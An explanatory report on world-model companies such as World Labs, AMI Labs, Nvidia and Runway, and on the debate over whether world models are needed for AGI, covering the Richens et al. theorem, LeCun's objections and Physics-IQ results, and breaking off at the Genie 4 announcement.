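World Labs has argued more fully than any other company for world models as a field of their own. Fei-Fei Li, who created the image database ImageNet, founded it in 2024 with Justin Johnson, Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall. Its first commercial product, Marble, turns text, images or video into a 3D scene that people can explore and edit. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) announced the product's general release on 12 November 2025, eleven weeks before Project Genie opened.

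Two days earlier, Li had explained the thinking behind it in *From Words to Worlds*. She calls spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, reason about and act in 3D space, the scaffolding of human cognition. One of her examples, The Decoder reported, is the discovery of DNA's structure, which Watson and Crick worked out with the help of metal and wire models. The example shows that some discoveries depend on spatial reasoning, but not that a machine needs a separate kind of model for it.

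According to Li's essay, a true world model must be generative (able to create consistent environments), multimodal (able to work with several kinds of input, such as text, images and gestures) and interactive (able to predict how actions change a scene). Marble meets the first two requirements but is weaker on the third. A user can move a wall or extend a room, but Marble doesn't predict what happens when somebody knocks over a vase. Genie 3 tries to predict such effects but has more trouble than Marble keeping a scene consistent.

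Li doesn't present this work as a route to AGI. She called AGI a marketing term rather than a scientific category on a podcast that Lyall summarized in *'Godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li on AGI, the limits of current AI*. She prefers Turing's question of whether machines can think and act in ways comparable to people. That goal is hard to distinguish from AGI as DeepMind's researchers define it, so she seems to disagree with them more about the term than about the goal.

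World Labs had raised about $230 million before February 2026 and then raised another $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026). Autodesk, which makes design software for architects and engineers, contributed $200 million of the new money, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026). In July the company moved further into robotics by buying SceniX (World Labs, 2026). On 28 September the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares. The deal had closed by 17 November, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026), and Fei-Fei Li became AMD's chief scientist. Her team is continuing its work on models and will also advise AMD's engineers on future hardware.

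### Why a stored scene behaves differently from generated video

Marble's main output is a set of Gaussian splats, which are small, semi-transparent blobs. Each has a stored position, size, color and opacity. To draw the scene, a computer works out where each blob falls in the picture. For a camera looking straight ahead, a blob X meters to the right and Z meters in front appears this many pixels to the right of the center:

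u = f · X / Z

Here f is a constant that depends on the lens. If f is 800, a lamp 1 meter to the right and 4 meters ahead appears 200 pixels from the center. When the camera moves half a meter to the right, the lamp is half a meter to its right and appears 100 pixels from the center. When the camera moves back, the lamp returns to 200 pixels, however much time has passed. Errors don't build up because the computer draws every picture from the same stored numbers, which a frame-by-frame model doesn't have.

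Splats look convincing, but they have no solid surfaces. The computer gets the color of a pixel, C, by adding up the colors of the blobs that cover it, from front to back:

C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

In this sum, c is a blob's color and α is its opacity. If the front blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the next one 0.5, they supply 60% and 20% of the color, and whatever lies behind them supplies the other 20%. This works well for hair, leaves and glass, but a ball thrown at a wall of splats would go straight through, so Marble can also produce a collider mesh, a simplified solid shape for physics software. *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces*, an article on Marble's release, also lists a more detailed mesh that artists can edit.

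Sharing a stored scene also takes little computing power. Once Marble has generated the scene, visitors can view it as often as they like on their own ordinary computers, but generated video needs a large model to run for as long as anyone is watching. Fortune reported that Odyssey, a start-up whose model streams interactive video, needs one Nvidia H200 chip for each simultaneous user.

Nothing in a stored scene happens by itself, which is a major weakness. The scene records where a milk carton is and what it looks like, but not how heavy it is or how milk spills. Somebody has to add those properties and run a physics engine, the software that calculates motion and collisions in games. *Game Worlds on Tap*, in an early comparison, describes Genie 2 as doing the work of both the graphics and the physics engine, while World Labs produced a 3D mesh and relied on other software for the physics,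 the player's character and the rules of the game.

Video models can show anything that resembles their training videos, including smoke, animals and spilled milk, without anyone writing rules for it. eWeek's *World Models Just Got Their GPT-2 Moment* describes how a user of Odyssey-2 Pro can type "a kitten appears" during a session and immediately see one in a 720p stream at 22 frames a second. A developer adding the same kitten to a stored scene would have to build its body, animate it and program its behavior, but that kitten would still exist after the player looked away.

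World Labs has tried to combine the two approaches. Its *RTFM* (2025) presents a model that generates video frame by frame, as Genie does. It estimates that keeping an hour of interactive 4K video consistent at 60 frames a second would require a model to process well over 100 million tokens, which the company calls neither feasible nor affordable on current hardware.

RTFM avoids this by labeling every frame with the camera's position and direction. To generate a new view, it retrieves only the frames from nearby. Suppose a visitor has walked through 20 rooms and the system has saved 500 frames in each. When the visitor returns to the first room, RTFM can use a few of that room's 500 frames instead of all 10,000. Each new frame therefore takes about the same amount of computation however long the visit lasts, and World Labs says that the world "will never be forgotten".

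The promise of unlimited memory is easier to keep because RTFM's worlds are static. In a changing world, someone might close a door after the system had saved a frame of it open, and retrieving that frame could open the door again. World Labs lists changing worlds as a future extension. Genie 3 already has to remember a place while things in it change, so its one minute of memory isn't directly comparable with RTFM's.

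World Labs' *Atlas*, published on 1 September 2026, describes a much larger model that produces both video and stored scenes. For each picture, Atlas can also estimate a depth map, which gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Once the distance Z is known, rearranging the formula above to X = u · Z / f turns the pixels into points in space, which Atlas can then turn into splats.

World Labs tested how accurately Atlas places these points from only a few photographs. Across seven collections of scenes, its average error was 2.5% of the distance, compared with 2.9% for the best of five specialized models. For an object two meters away, a 2.5% error is 5 centimeters. A robot could steer around a table with that much error but would miss the handle of a mug.

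In a second test, people judged which of two models better followed a planned camera movement. They chose Atlas over five rival video models between 75% and 94% of the time. The margin is partly due to Atlas receiving the exact camera path while its rivals received only a description in words. World Labs acknowledges that better prompts might have helped some of the rival models.

For robotics, the company filmed two large spaces with a phone, gave Atlas 24 frames of each, and used it to generate what a robot's cameras would see along different routes. Atlas can also help build simulations of objects for a robot to handle, including soft ones. The company demonstrated only the simulations and gave no success rates for real robots.

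Atlas was at first too slow to explore live. On 5 November, World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) introduced a faster version that streams up to 15 frames a second from chips in a data center. The company says this is "not cheap compared to local rendering methods", so Frameboy brings back the running cost that stored scenes avoid. World Labs released Atlas with tools for outside developers a week later, according to its *Research & Insights*.

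### AMI Labs, Nvidia, Runway and the Asian projects

AMI Labs is working on a model that generates neither pictures nor 3D scenes. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, launched the company in March 2026. The initials stand for "advanced machine intelligence", which he prefers to the term AGI. LeCun objects that predicting every pixel wastes effort on details that don't matter. His approach turns each observation, o, into an abstract state, s, which is a list of numbers, and predicts the next state from the current one and the action:

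sₜ = E(oₜ)

ŝₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ)

The network E produces the state, and the network P makes the prediction. For a car passing a tree, a useful state would include the position of the trunk but not the movement of each leaf. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent also learned from compressed predictions, but their compressor had to be able to rebuild the picture, which LeCun's method does not require. People cannot play in such a model or judge it by eye, so the test is whether an agent that uses it makes better decisions.

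In January 2025, Nvidia released Cosmos, a set of downloadable models for companies that build robots and self-driving cars. One Cosmos model predicts future video. Another makes the plain-looking output of a physics simulator look realistic, so engineers can train a robot on lifelike images while keeping the simulator's exact positions. Nvidia can afford to give the models away because it sells the chips developers need to run them.

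Runway, a New York company known for video tools for filmmakers, announced GWM-1 in December 2025. It generates video frame by frame in real time, with separate versions for explorable worlds, talking characters and robotics. The robotics version predicts what a robot's camera will see after a given movement, and DeepMind's researchers used Veo 2 for the same task. Runway raised $315 million in February 2026, partly to train larger world models. PixVerse's R1 also streams video that changes as the user types, but it is used mainly for entertainment.

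South Korea's government dropped Naver, the country's largest search company, and NC AI, a subsidiary of the game developer NCSoft, from its program for national AI models in January 2026. Both have since worked on world models. Researchers at Naver and Korean universities built a model of Seoul that retrieves street-view photographs taken near the user's position and generates video to match them. The method resembles RTFM's but uses real photographs instead of saved frames, which keeps the generated streets close to the real ones. NC AI is developing a world model for training robots.

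The table compares these systems with Genie 3.

| System | Output | Real time? | Main users | What the company claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 (Google DeepMind) | Video frames | Yes | Subscribers, researchers, Waymo | A stepping stone to AGI |
| Neural world simulator (Tesla) | Video for eight cameras | Yes, at lower computing settings | Tesla's engineers | Safer testing of cars, and later robots |
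| xAI's planned models | Interactive 3D environments | Not known | xAI's game studio | Games and robotics |
| Marble (World Labs) | Stored 3D scene | Drawn live once generated | Designers, game developers, robotics teams | Spatial intelligence |
| Atlas (World Labs) | Video frames, depth maps, stored 3D scene | In the Frameboy version | Designers, developers, robotics teams | Spatial intelligence |
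| AMI Labs' models | Abstract state | Not meant for viewing | The company's researchers | A better basis for planning than language models |
| Cosmos (Nvidia) | Video frames | Not its main purpose | Robot and car developers | Training data for physical AI |
| GWM-1 (Runway) | Video frames | Yes | Media companies, robotics teams | General simulation of the world |
| R1 (PixVerse) | Video frames | Yes | Consumers | A new interactive medium |
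| Seoul model (Naver) | Video frames based on street photographs | Not its main purpose | Researchers | Simulation of a real city |
| NC AI's model | Predictions for robot training | Not known | Robot developers | More capable robots |

### How far they are in one race

Li has tried to sort out the terminology herself. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), which she wrote with her team, calls "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". It starts from the loop in which an agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives a new observation. The state is everything that is true of the world at that moment, including things the agent can't see. The essay divides world models by which part of this loop they produce:

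- A *renderer* produces observations, oₜ₊₁, as pictures for people to look at. Li puts Genie 3 here, along with her own company's RTFM.
- A *simulator* produces the state, sₜ₊₁, with shapes and physics that other software can calculate with.
- A *planner* produces the action, aₜ, that an agent should take next.

This is a helpful way to compare products, but it stretches the term "world model" further. A planner can choose actions without predicting anything, so it isn't necessarily one in the usual sense. Marble doesn't fit that sense very well either, because it produces the starting state and a physics engine has to predict everything that follows.

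The essay argues that simulators matter most, because renderers aim to look plausible and "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot". This is fair for buildings, since architects need measurements, but too strong for robots. Sharma and colleagues' robots improved more on average from practice in a video model than in a physics simulator. The video model was specialized for robots, but it needed no stored 3D scene. World Labs, which sells 3D scenes, also has a commercial interest in the argument.

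Li expects the categories to merge. TMTPost's *Fei-Fei Li Lays Out Vision for Spatial Intelligence and Hybrid World Models* quotes her as saying that predicting the next frame is powerful but "collapses a 3D world into 2D frames". She predicts that world generators and physics engines will eventually combine, and her essay describes a single model that could render, simulate and plan. If that is possible, today's different products are early steps toward the same kind of model, and the companies are competing for one goal. Atlas is some evidence that part of this is possible, since it produces both pictures and 3D scenes. But World Labs has yet to show that the same model can plan, and in the essay she calls combining all three abilities the field's defining open problem.

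For now, the companies compete directly in only a few markets. Runway, PixVerse, Odyssey and Google all offer interactive video to the public. Nvidia, World Labs, Runway and NC AI all want robot makers to use their simulations. Tesla and Waymo compete for passengers, but each keeps its simulator for its own cars. Some companies also fund supposed rivals. Nvidia, while developing Cosmos, invested in World Labs' February round alongside AMD, its main competitor in AI chips.

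Steve Jang of the venture firm Kindred Ventures told Fortune (2026) that he expects "many different types of models" rather than one that does everything. His firm has backed Overworld, which focuses on interactive worlds, and Causal Labs, which predicts the weather. Both count as world-model companies, but more accurate weather forecasts would not improve Overworld's interactive worlds.

Investment in the field is therefore weak evidence for DeepMind's claim about AGI. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* that AMD bought World Labs to design better chips for new uses of AI and to compete with Nvidia. Autodesk's customers design buildings and machines, and Tesla needs to test cars. All of these investments could pay off even if AGI does not need a world model.

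## The dispute over whether world models lead to AGI

Hassabis, LeCun and Li agree that AI needs some model of the physical world but disagree about what kind. Progress in language models has also made it less clear that anyone needs to build such a model separately.

### The case for the claim

Hassabis starts from imagination, which he called "a type of simulation" at Cannes Lions, an advertising festival, in June 2026. Simulation lets an intelligence try out many possibilities before it picks one. *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI* (Albergotti, 2026) connects this view to a 2007 paper from his time as a neuroscientist. Hassabis had studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and found that remembering and imagining appeared to share a mechanism. Memory rebuilds past scenes, and imagination combines pieces of them into new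 ones.

The next step in the argument is that text can't teach a machine enough to imagine the physical world. In O'Brien (2026), *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Martin Hebert gives the example of picking up a coffee mug, which involves the shape of the mug, the motion of the hand and the contact between them. People seldom write such things down, because their readers already know them. Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind extends the argument beyond robots, telling The Asia Business Daily that high-level reasoning has to take both text and the physical world into account.

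Hassabis leaves some room for doubt. In May he told Semafor that he could imagine AI planning in pictures instead of words, as people do, and that this was "almost certainly going to be needed", but he added that AI systems might find a way around it. The doubt is reasonable, because the human brain shows only that one kind of planner uses imagination. Showing that AGI needs a world model would require an argument that covers every possible agent.

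### A proof about general agents

Richens, Abel and two colleagues at Google DeepMind give an argument of this kind in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They wanted to know whether there is a "model-free" path to human-level AI, in which an agent learns what to do without learning how the world works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended that idea in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model. For example, a robot that can look at a table doesn't have to predict where the table is.

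In their proof, a world model is an estimate of the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′:

P(s′ | s, a)

A state is a complete description of the situation, and needn't be a picture. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities never change.
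- The agent can observe the whole state.
- The agent always responds in the same way to the same history and goal.

A goal can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a series of actions, or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

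Richens and colleagues call an agent competent if its chance of achieving a goal is close enough to the best that any agent could manage:

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent)

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, a competent agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time. It must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent works or was trained.

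The proof shows how to work out an agent's predictions from its choices. Suppose a robot's gripper closes successfully on a mug with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal with two options. The robot can press a green button and then make ten attempts of which at most k succeed, or press a red button and then make ten attempts of which more than k succeed. Every attempt must use the same movement from the same position, so the robot can't influence the count. It can improve its chances only by pressing the button for the more likely outcome.

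| k | Chance that at most k attempts succeed | Chance that more than k succeed | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

The observer repeats the question with different values of k. The robot switches from red to green at 7, so the observer can infer that the gripper works about seven times in ten. A robot that acted as if the chance were 50% would switch at 5. It would then achieve the goal for k = 5 only 15% of the time instead of a possible 85%, so it wouldn't count as competent. An agent that is good at such goals must therefore be right about the gripper.

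More attempts allow a finer estimate, so agents that can handle deeper goals reveal more. Writing P̂ for the estimate that the observer recovers, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the mug, where P is 0.7, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Depth of goals, n | Agent at least 90% as successful as the best (δ = 0.1) | Agent at least 10% as successful as the best (δ = 0.9) |
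|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The last column is more surprising because it shows that an agent that usually fails must still contain an accurate model if it has even a modest chance of achieving very long goals.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose a manoeuvre causes a crash once in a thousand times. If n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.005, so the estimated crash rate could be zero or almost six times the true rate. This is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to extract a model of dangerous situations from a capable driving system.

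Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are also an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any part of a world model from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. An agent needs a model only when it has to look more than one step ahead.

The researchers tested the method on a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell as the agents mastered deeper goals, at about the rate the formula predicts. This is encouraging, but a real environment such as a kitchen has far more than 20 states.

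Real robots can't observe everything, and many AI systems choose their actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. An agent that acts partly at random must still learn about its environment, but the model recovered from it is less precise. In the mug example, with a depth of 101 and δ of 0.1, the maximum error rises from 0.07 to about 0.11. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be competent at fewer goals than the original theorem required.

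### Why the proof is not an argument for Genie

Richens and colleagues point out that they prove a model exists in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem, even though a table doesn't imagine anything. A language model that could reliably run a warehouse would also satisfy it, even if it had never generated an image.

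The proof therefore supports Hassabis's claim that a world model is essential for AGI only if the term is broad enough to include knowledge spread through the parameters of a system like Gemini. It gives no reason to think that AGI needs a separate system that generates video. It also doesn't show that such a system leads to AGI, since an accurate simulator with no goals is not an agent.

Richens and colleagues conclude that if an agent can't avoid learning a world model, researchers may as well build an explicit one, which lets the agent learn from less data and lets people check its plans for safety. This is a good reason to study world models, but it applies equally to LeCun's abstract models and to Dreamer 4, so it doesn't settle whether a model should generate visual scenes that people can explore.

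The proof also covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. An agent that can carry out any long task on a computer must contain a model of the computer, but it could be unable to handle a mug. Whether AGI must contain a model of physical things therefore depends, again, on how AGI is defined. It must if AGI includes physical skill, as Hassabis thinks it does, but it might not have to under Morris and colleagues' definition.

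Richens and his co-author Tom Everitt had shown in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide range of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Suppose the light on a kettle is always on when the water is heating. An agent in that kitchen can achieve its goals without knowing whether the light heats the water, until somebody removes the bulb. This result is more favourable to DeepMind's plan to train agents in many different worlds, because variety lets an agent tell causes from coincidences. But the variety helps only if causes work the same way in the generated worlds as in the real one. If removing the bulb in a generated kitchen stopped the water from heating, the agent would wrongly learn that the light heats the water.

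### The argument from experience

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, address how an agent should learn, whereas the theorem concerns what a capable agent has learned. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that a system trained to imitate people can't go far beyond what people already know, and that the supply of high-quality human data is running out. An agent that acts and observes the results produces its own data, which improves as the agent does.

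Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from what happens in the world. If a person judges a proposed action before anyone tries it, the agent can't discover an action that is better than the person realizes. Their main example of success is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs and produced 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

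AlphaProof's success is probably the best argument for giving agents somewhere to practice, and that argument is close to DeepMind's stated reason for building Genie. But AlphaProof could learn so much because a proof checker applies the rules of logic exactly. Genie's simulations have no comparable guarantee of accuracy, and in DeepMind's experiments with SIMA 2, another AI model had to decide whether the agent had succeeded.

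Sutton himself opposes the use of synthetic data. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student and the co-founder of their company Oak Lab, call it "a big mistake". They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so every model of it is an approximation that the agent has to keep correcting. A simulator that was trained once and never updated would become less accurate as the world changed.

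Practice in a simulator can still create skill that nobody put into the simulator. AlphaZero became better than any human at chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, which contain no strategy. But practice doesn't add new information about the world. If Genie has never learned how a wet glass slips, an agent can't learn it in a kitchen Genie generates, however long it practices.

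Much of the evidence from robots suggests that real and generated experience work best together. Guo and colleagues improved their robot by alternating real attempts with generated ones, and most of the gain came from the real ones. This method also answers part of Sutton's objection, because it retrains the simulator on the results of the real attempts. Richens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their theorem. Where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, an agent will have to learn partly by acting, and the speed at which it can act will limit that learning.

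### LeCun's objection to predicting pixels

LeCun agrees that agents need world models. On a podcast quoted by O'Brien, he described a world model as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". He objects to models that predict those consequences pixel by pixel.

Training a model to predict every pixel could be wasteful. In a 720p frame, which has 921,600 pixels, a ball 30 pixels wide covers about 700, while a tree that fills a third of the picture covers about 307,000. If training weights every pixel equally, the tree counts more than 400 times as much as the ball. A model can then score better by predicting the leaves slightly more accurately than by getting the ball right, even though only the ball may matter to the agent. The exact movement of leaves in the wind is also impossible to predict, so much of this effort would achieve nothing.

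LeCun's alternative is to predict an abstract state and to measure the error there:

error = distance between P(E(oₜ), aₜ) and E(oₜ₊₁)

As before, the encoder E turns an observation into a list of numbers and P predicts the next list. E can leave out details such as the leaves, but it could also leave out everything by giving the same list for every picture. P's predictions would then always be perfect, but the lists would contain no information about the pictures. Researchers call this collapse, and they need special training methods to prevent it. Models that have to produce a picture don't have this problem, because leaving out everything would make the picture wrong.

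Meta tested the approach with V-JEPA 2, which it released in June 2025, while LeCun still worked there. The researchers trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings so that it could learn the effects of actions. To carry out a task, the robot received a photograph of the desired result. It used the model to predict the abstract state that would follow each of many possible movements, and made the movement whose predicted state was closest to that of the photograph. It then observed the scene again and repeated the process.

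They tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The arms picked up an object and put it down in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. Choosing a movement took about 16 seconds, compared with four minutes using Nvidia's Cosmos, which generates video. This is direct evidence that an agent can plan with a model that doesn't generate images, and that planning this way can be much faster.

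The tasks were simple, however, and the researchers also gave the robot photographs of intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the cup, which left it much less to plan. V-JEPA 2 is therefore a long way from the sort of planning Hassabis means when he talks about studying for a degree.

The argument about waste is also less decisive than it seems, because Genie 1 and Genie 2 predict compressed frames rather than individual raw pixels. Dreamer 4 trained inside a model that does the same. The remaining disagreement is over whether the compressed version should keep enough information to reconstruct the frame.

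LeCun's answer is attractive for a model with a single purpose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) states that a model needs to capture only "selected properties relevant to its intended purpose". But a general agent has many purposes, and nobody knows all of them in advance. For example, the movement of leaves doesn't matter to a car but helps a drone judge the wind. A model that keeps nearly everything wastes capacity, while one that discards too much can't recover it later. Video has another advantage for research, because a person or another AI system can see errors, such as a cup passing through a table, that nobody would notice in a list of numbers.

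Hassabis and LeCun disagree more sharply about language models. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) quotes Hassabis rejecting LeCun's view that large foundation models are "some kind of dead end". V-JEPA 2's results don't help resolve this disagreement, because a system could use a language model to choose goals and an abstract world model to carry them out.

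### Convincing pictures and wrong physics

Another objection is that video models learn what the world looks like without learning how it works. Li's essay, as O'Brien quotes it, mentions a video model that produces "gorgeous but physically impossible flames". TechRadar's opinion piece *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* also argues that Google's convincing fake worlds don't show an understanding of the real one.

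Researchers from Google DeepMind and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT built a test called Physics-IQ to measure how well video models predict physical events. They filmed 66 events, such as collisions and flowing liquids, from three angles. A video model gets the beginning of an event and generates the next five seconds. The test compares where, when and how much things move in the generated video and in the real one.

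Two real recordings of the same event differ slightly, because dominoes never fall in quite the same way twice. The researchers therefore filmed everything twice and set a score of 100% at the level of agreement between the two recordings, so that models don't lose points for differences nobody could predict.

In the early 2025 results, the best model scored 29.5%. OpenAI's Sora scored only about 10%, even though an AI judge found its videos the hardest to tell from real ones. At least among those models, looking real had little to do with behaving correctly, which counts against Hassabis's idea that generating a scene well enough to satisfy the human eye is a sign of understanding it.

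Physics-IQ put several of the models at a disadvantage because they accept only a single image as a starting point, which doesn't show how things are moving. All of the models also predate Genie 3, so their scores don't show how well current systems would do. The method remains useful because it compares a prediction with a real event, which nobody can do by looking at the generated video alone.

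Physics-IQ also tests only whether a model can continue a scene. An agent needs to predict the effects of its own actions, and a model that accurately predicts a falling domino could still be bad at predicting the result of a push. The robot studies come closer to testing this because they feed recorded movements into the model and compare the results with what the real robot did.

DeepMind has published evidence for its side of the dispute. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer and colleagues tested DeepMind's video model Veo 3 on problems it had not been trained to solve, such as finding the edges of objects, completing a symmetrical pattern and moving a marker through a maze. They gave Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, then checked whether the video it generated contained the solution. Given ten attempts at each small maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of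 them, while the earlier Veo 2 solved 14%.

The rapid improvement suggests that training on video produces some abilities useful beyond making videos. To move a marker through a maze, a model has to keep the walls in place and find a route, frame by frame. But a maze on a screen has no friction or weight, so success at mazes is evidence of visual reasoning and only weak evidence of whether the same model can predict how a physical object, such as a slipping mug, will move.

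The two sets of results are therefore compatible. How much the physical errors matter also depends on what the model is used for. Choromanski and colleagues could rank robot controllers with a video model that sometimes made objects appear from nowhere, but predicting whether a gripper will crack an egg requires more accurate physics.

### The progress of language models

Mathematical proofs by language models are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the claim that AGI needs something like Genie. In June 2026, 凤凰网's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026) reported that Hassabis doubted that models working on text and code alone, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could reach AGI. That October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem in analysis. In November, another of Anthropic's models, guided by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann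 hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859.

Google DeepMind, which owns Genie, is a rival of both companies, so it is safe to assume that neither trained its models in Genie's worlds. Hassabis said in January that Anthropic did not make image or world models.

These results show that a system can do some of the hardest intellectual work without practicing in generated 3D environments, but they don't show that it has no world model. Richens and colleagues' reasoning implies that a system that can reliably complete long tasks on a computer must have learned how its actions change things there. It just doesn't seem to need video of physical places, such as kitchens.

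Hassabis answered this objection at Davos, before either proof appeared. He said that coming up with an important new conjecture is much harder than solving one. "Doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve," he told Kantrowitz, referring to the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Riemann hypothesis is far more important than most of those, but a person still had to think of it. In June he suggested that the missing creativity may depend on understanding the physical world, as when Einstein pictured himself travelling close to the speed of light.

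Einstein's thought experiments give Hassabis's argument from creativity only limited support. They show that one great physicist used physical imagery, but they don't show that relativity required it. A mathematician might reach the same equations by studying their symmetries. If a language-based system ever passes Hassabis's test of rediscovering relativity, his argument will be hard to maintain.

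Physical skill is a better place to look for a need for world models, and language models have made some progress there too. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot and set them ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, according to the firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*

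A system designed mainly for language and code can therefore control a body to some extent, which makes it harder to argue that an agent must train in generated worlds before it can act in the physical one. But a simulated humanoid doesn't have worn joints or slippery floors, and a robot that fails in 39 of 100 attempts is still unreliable. These systems are trained on images as well as text, so some of what GPT-6.2 Astra learned about bodies may have come from images. That would support Hassabis's view that text isn't enough.

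The strength of the evidence against the claim depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI means matching skilled adults at most cognitive tasks, progress in mathematics and programming is strong evidence that generated worlds aren't necessary. If it also includes an athlete's control of the body, that progress is almost irrelevant, and the humanoid test is only weak evidence. A fairer test would compare two robots with the same language model, only one of which had practiced in generated worlds, on real tasks new to both. SIMA 2's success in 3D games can't substitute for such a test, because most of its experience came from conventional games.

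### What Hassabis thinks is still missing

Hassabis does not always include world models when he lists what AGI still needs. A forum post from December 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, highlights two items from a DeepMind podcast: continual learning and world models. In the Davos interview a month later, world models came up separately from the main list. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* reports that the gaps he named at the AI summit in New Delhi in February were continual learning, long-term planning and consistency.

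Demis Hassabis gave the fullest explanation in an interview with Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator, which a Korean website translated as *딥마인드 Demis Hassabis가 말하는 Agent, Memory, 과학의 미래*. He listed continual learning, long-term reasoning, memory and consistency. He did not list world models separately, although later in the interview he mentioned Genie as one reason for building Gemini to handle images and sound as well as text.

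A world model could help most with long-term reasoning, because planning depends on accurate predictions. Its connection with the other three is weaker.

Hassabis told Tan that continual learning would let an agent adapt to the particular place where it works. Without it, he says, agents can be very useful for parts of a job but can't take over the whole job. A world model that stops learning after training has the same defect. For example, a robot in a new house where one door sticks needs to update its model of that door.

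On *memory*, he objects to the usual method of putting everything into the model's context, the material it can consult while working. Storing a fact is different from finding it when it matters, and a context of ten million tokens also stores unimportant or wrong information. Genie needs a solution as much as Gemini does, since it has to remember a house that the player left several minutes ago.

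Hassabis uses *consistency* differently from the announcements about Genie, where it means that a tree, for example, stays where it was. He is talking about systems that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and then make an elementary mistake because somebody phrased a question differently. He gives Tan an example from chess, in which a model recognizes that a move is a blunder, fails to find a better one, and plays the blunder anyway. The model predicted the consequences correctly but used the prediction badly, so a better world model wouldn't have prevented the blunder.

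He is less sure how many discoveries are still to come. At Davos he leaned toward thinking that AGI needs one or two more big breakthroughs. He told Tan that the chances of needing them were about even, and that improving existing methods might be enough. Kim Jong-yoon, the head of a Korean AI company, relayed a higher number after an event in Seoul. Kim said he had asked at a round table why AI systems are so uneven, and was told that three or four fundamental innovations would be needed (Son, 2026).

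Hassabis's confidence about the date grew faster than the list shrank. In May he told Axios, in *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 possible, because the industry seemed to have found the right technical path. He pointed to progress in agents and said coding agents were making engineers much more productive. In August he stepped down as DeepMind's CEO and became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. He said then that AGI was "close at hand", according to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). If coding agents are the main reason for his shorter forecast, the forecast isn't evidence that world models are working.

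Hassabis has also described two ways a world model might fit into the finished system. At Davos, he said the plan was to merge video, images and language into one model. He told Tan that a general AI would probably use specialized systems such as AlphaFold as tools, because this is more efficient than putting everything into one enormous model. Genie could become one of these tools, which Gemini would use to simulate the result of an action. In that case, an AGI could exist without Genie but would be worse at some tasks.

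## October and November 2026: Genie 4 and the claim repeated

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). Genie 4 generates an interactive world while Gemini models help to plan what happens in it, so Gemini supports the world model rather than the reverse. The main additions were sound, more advanced physics, more natural human movement and steering by Gemini.

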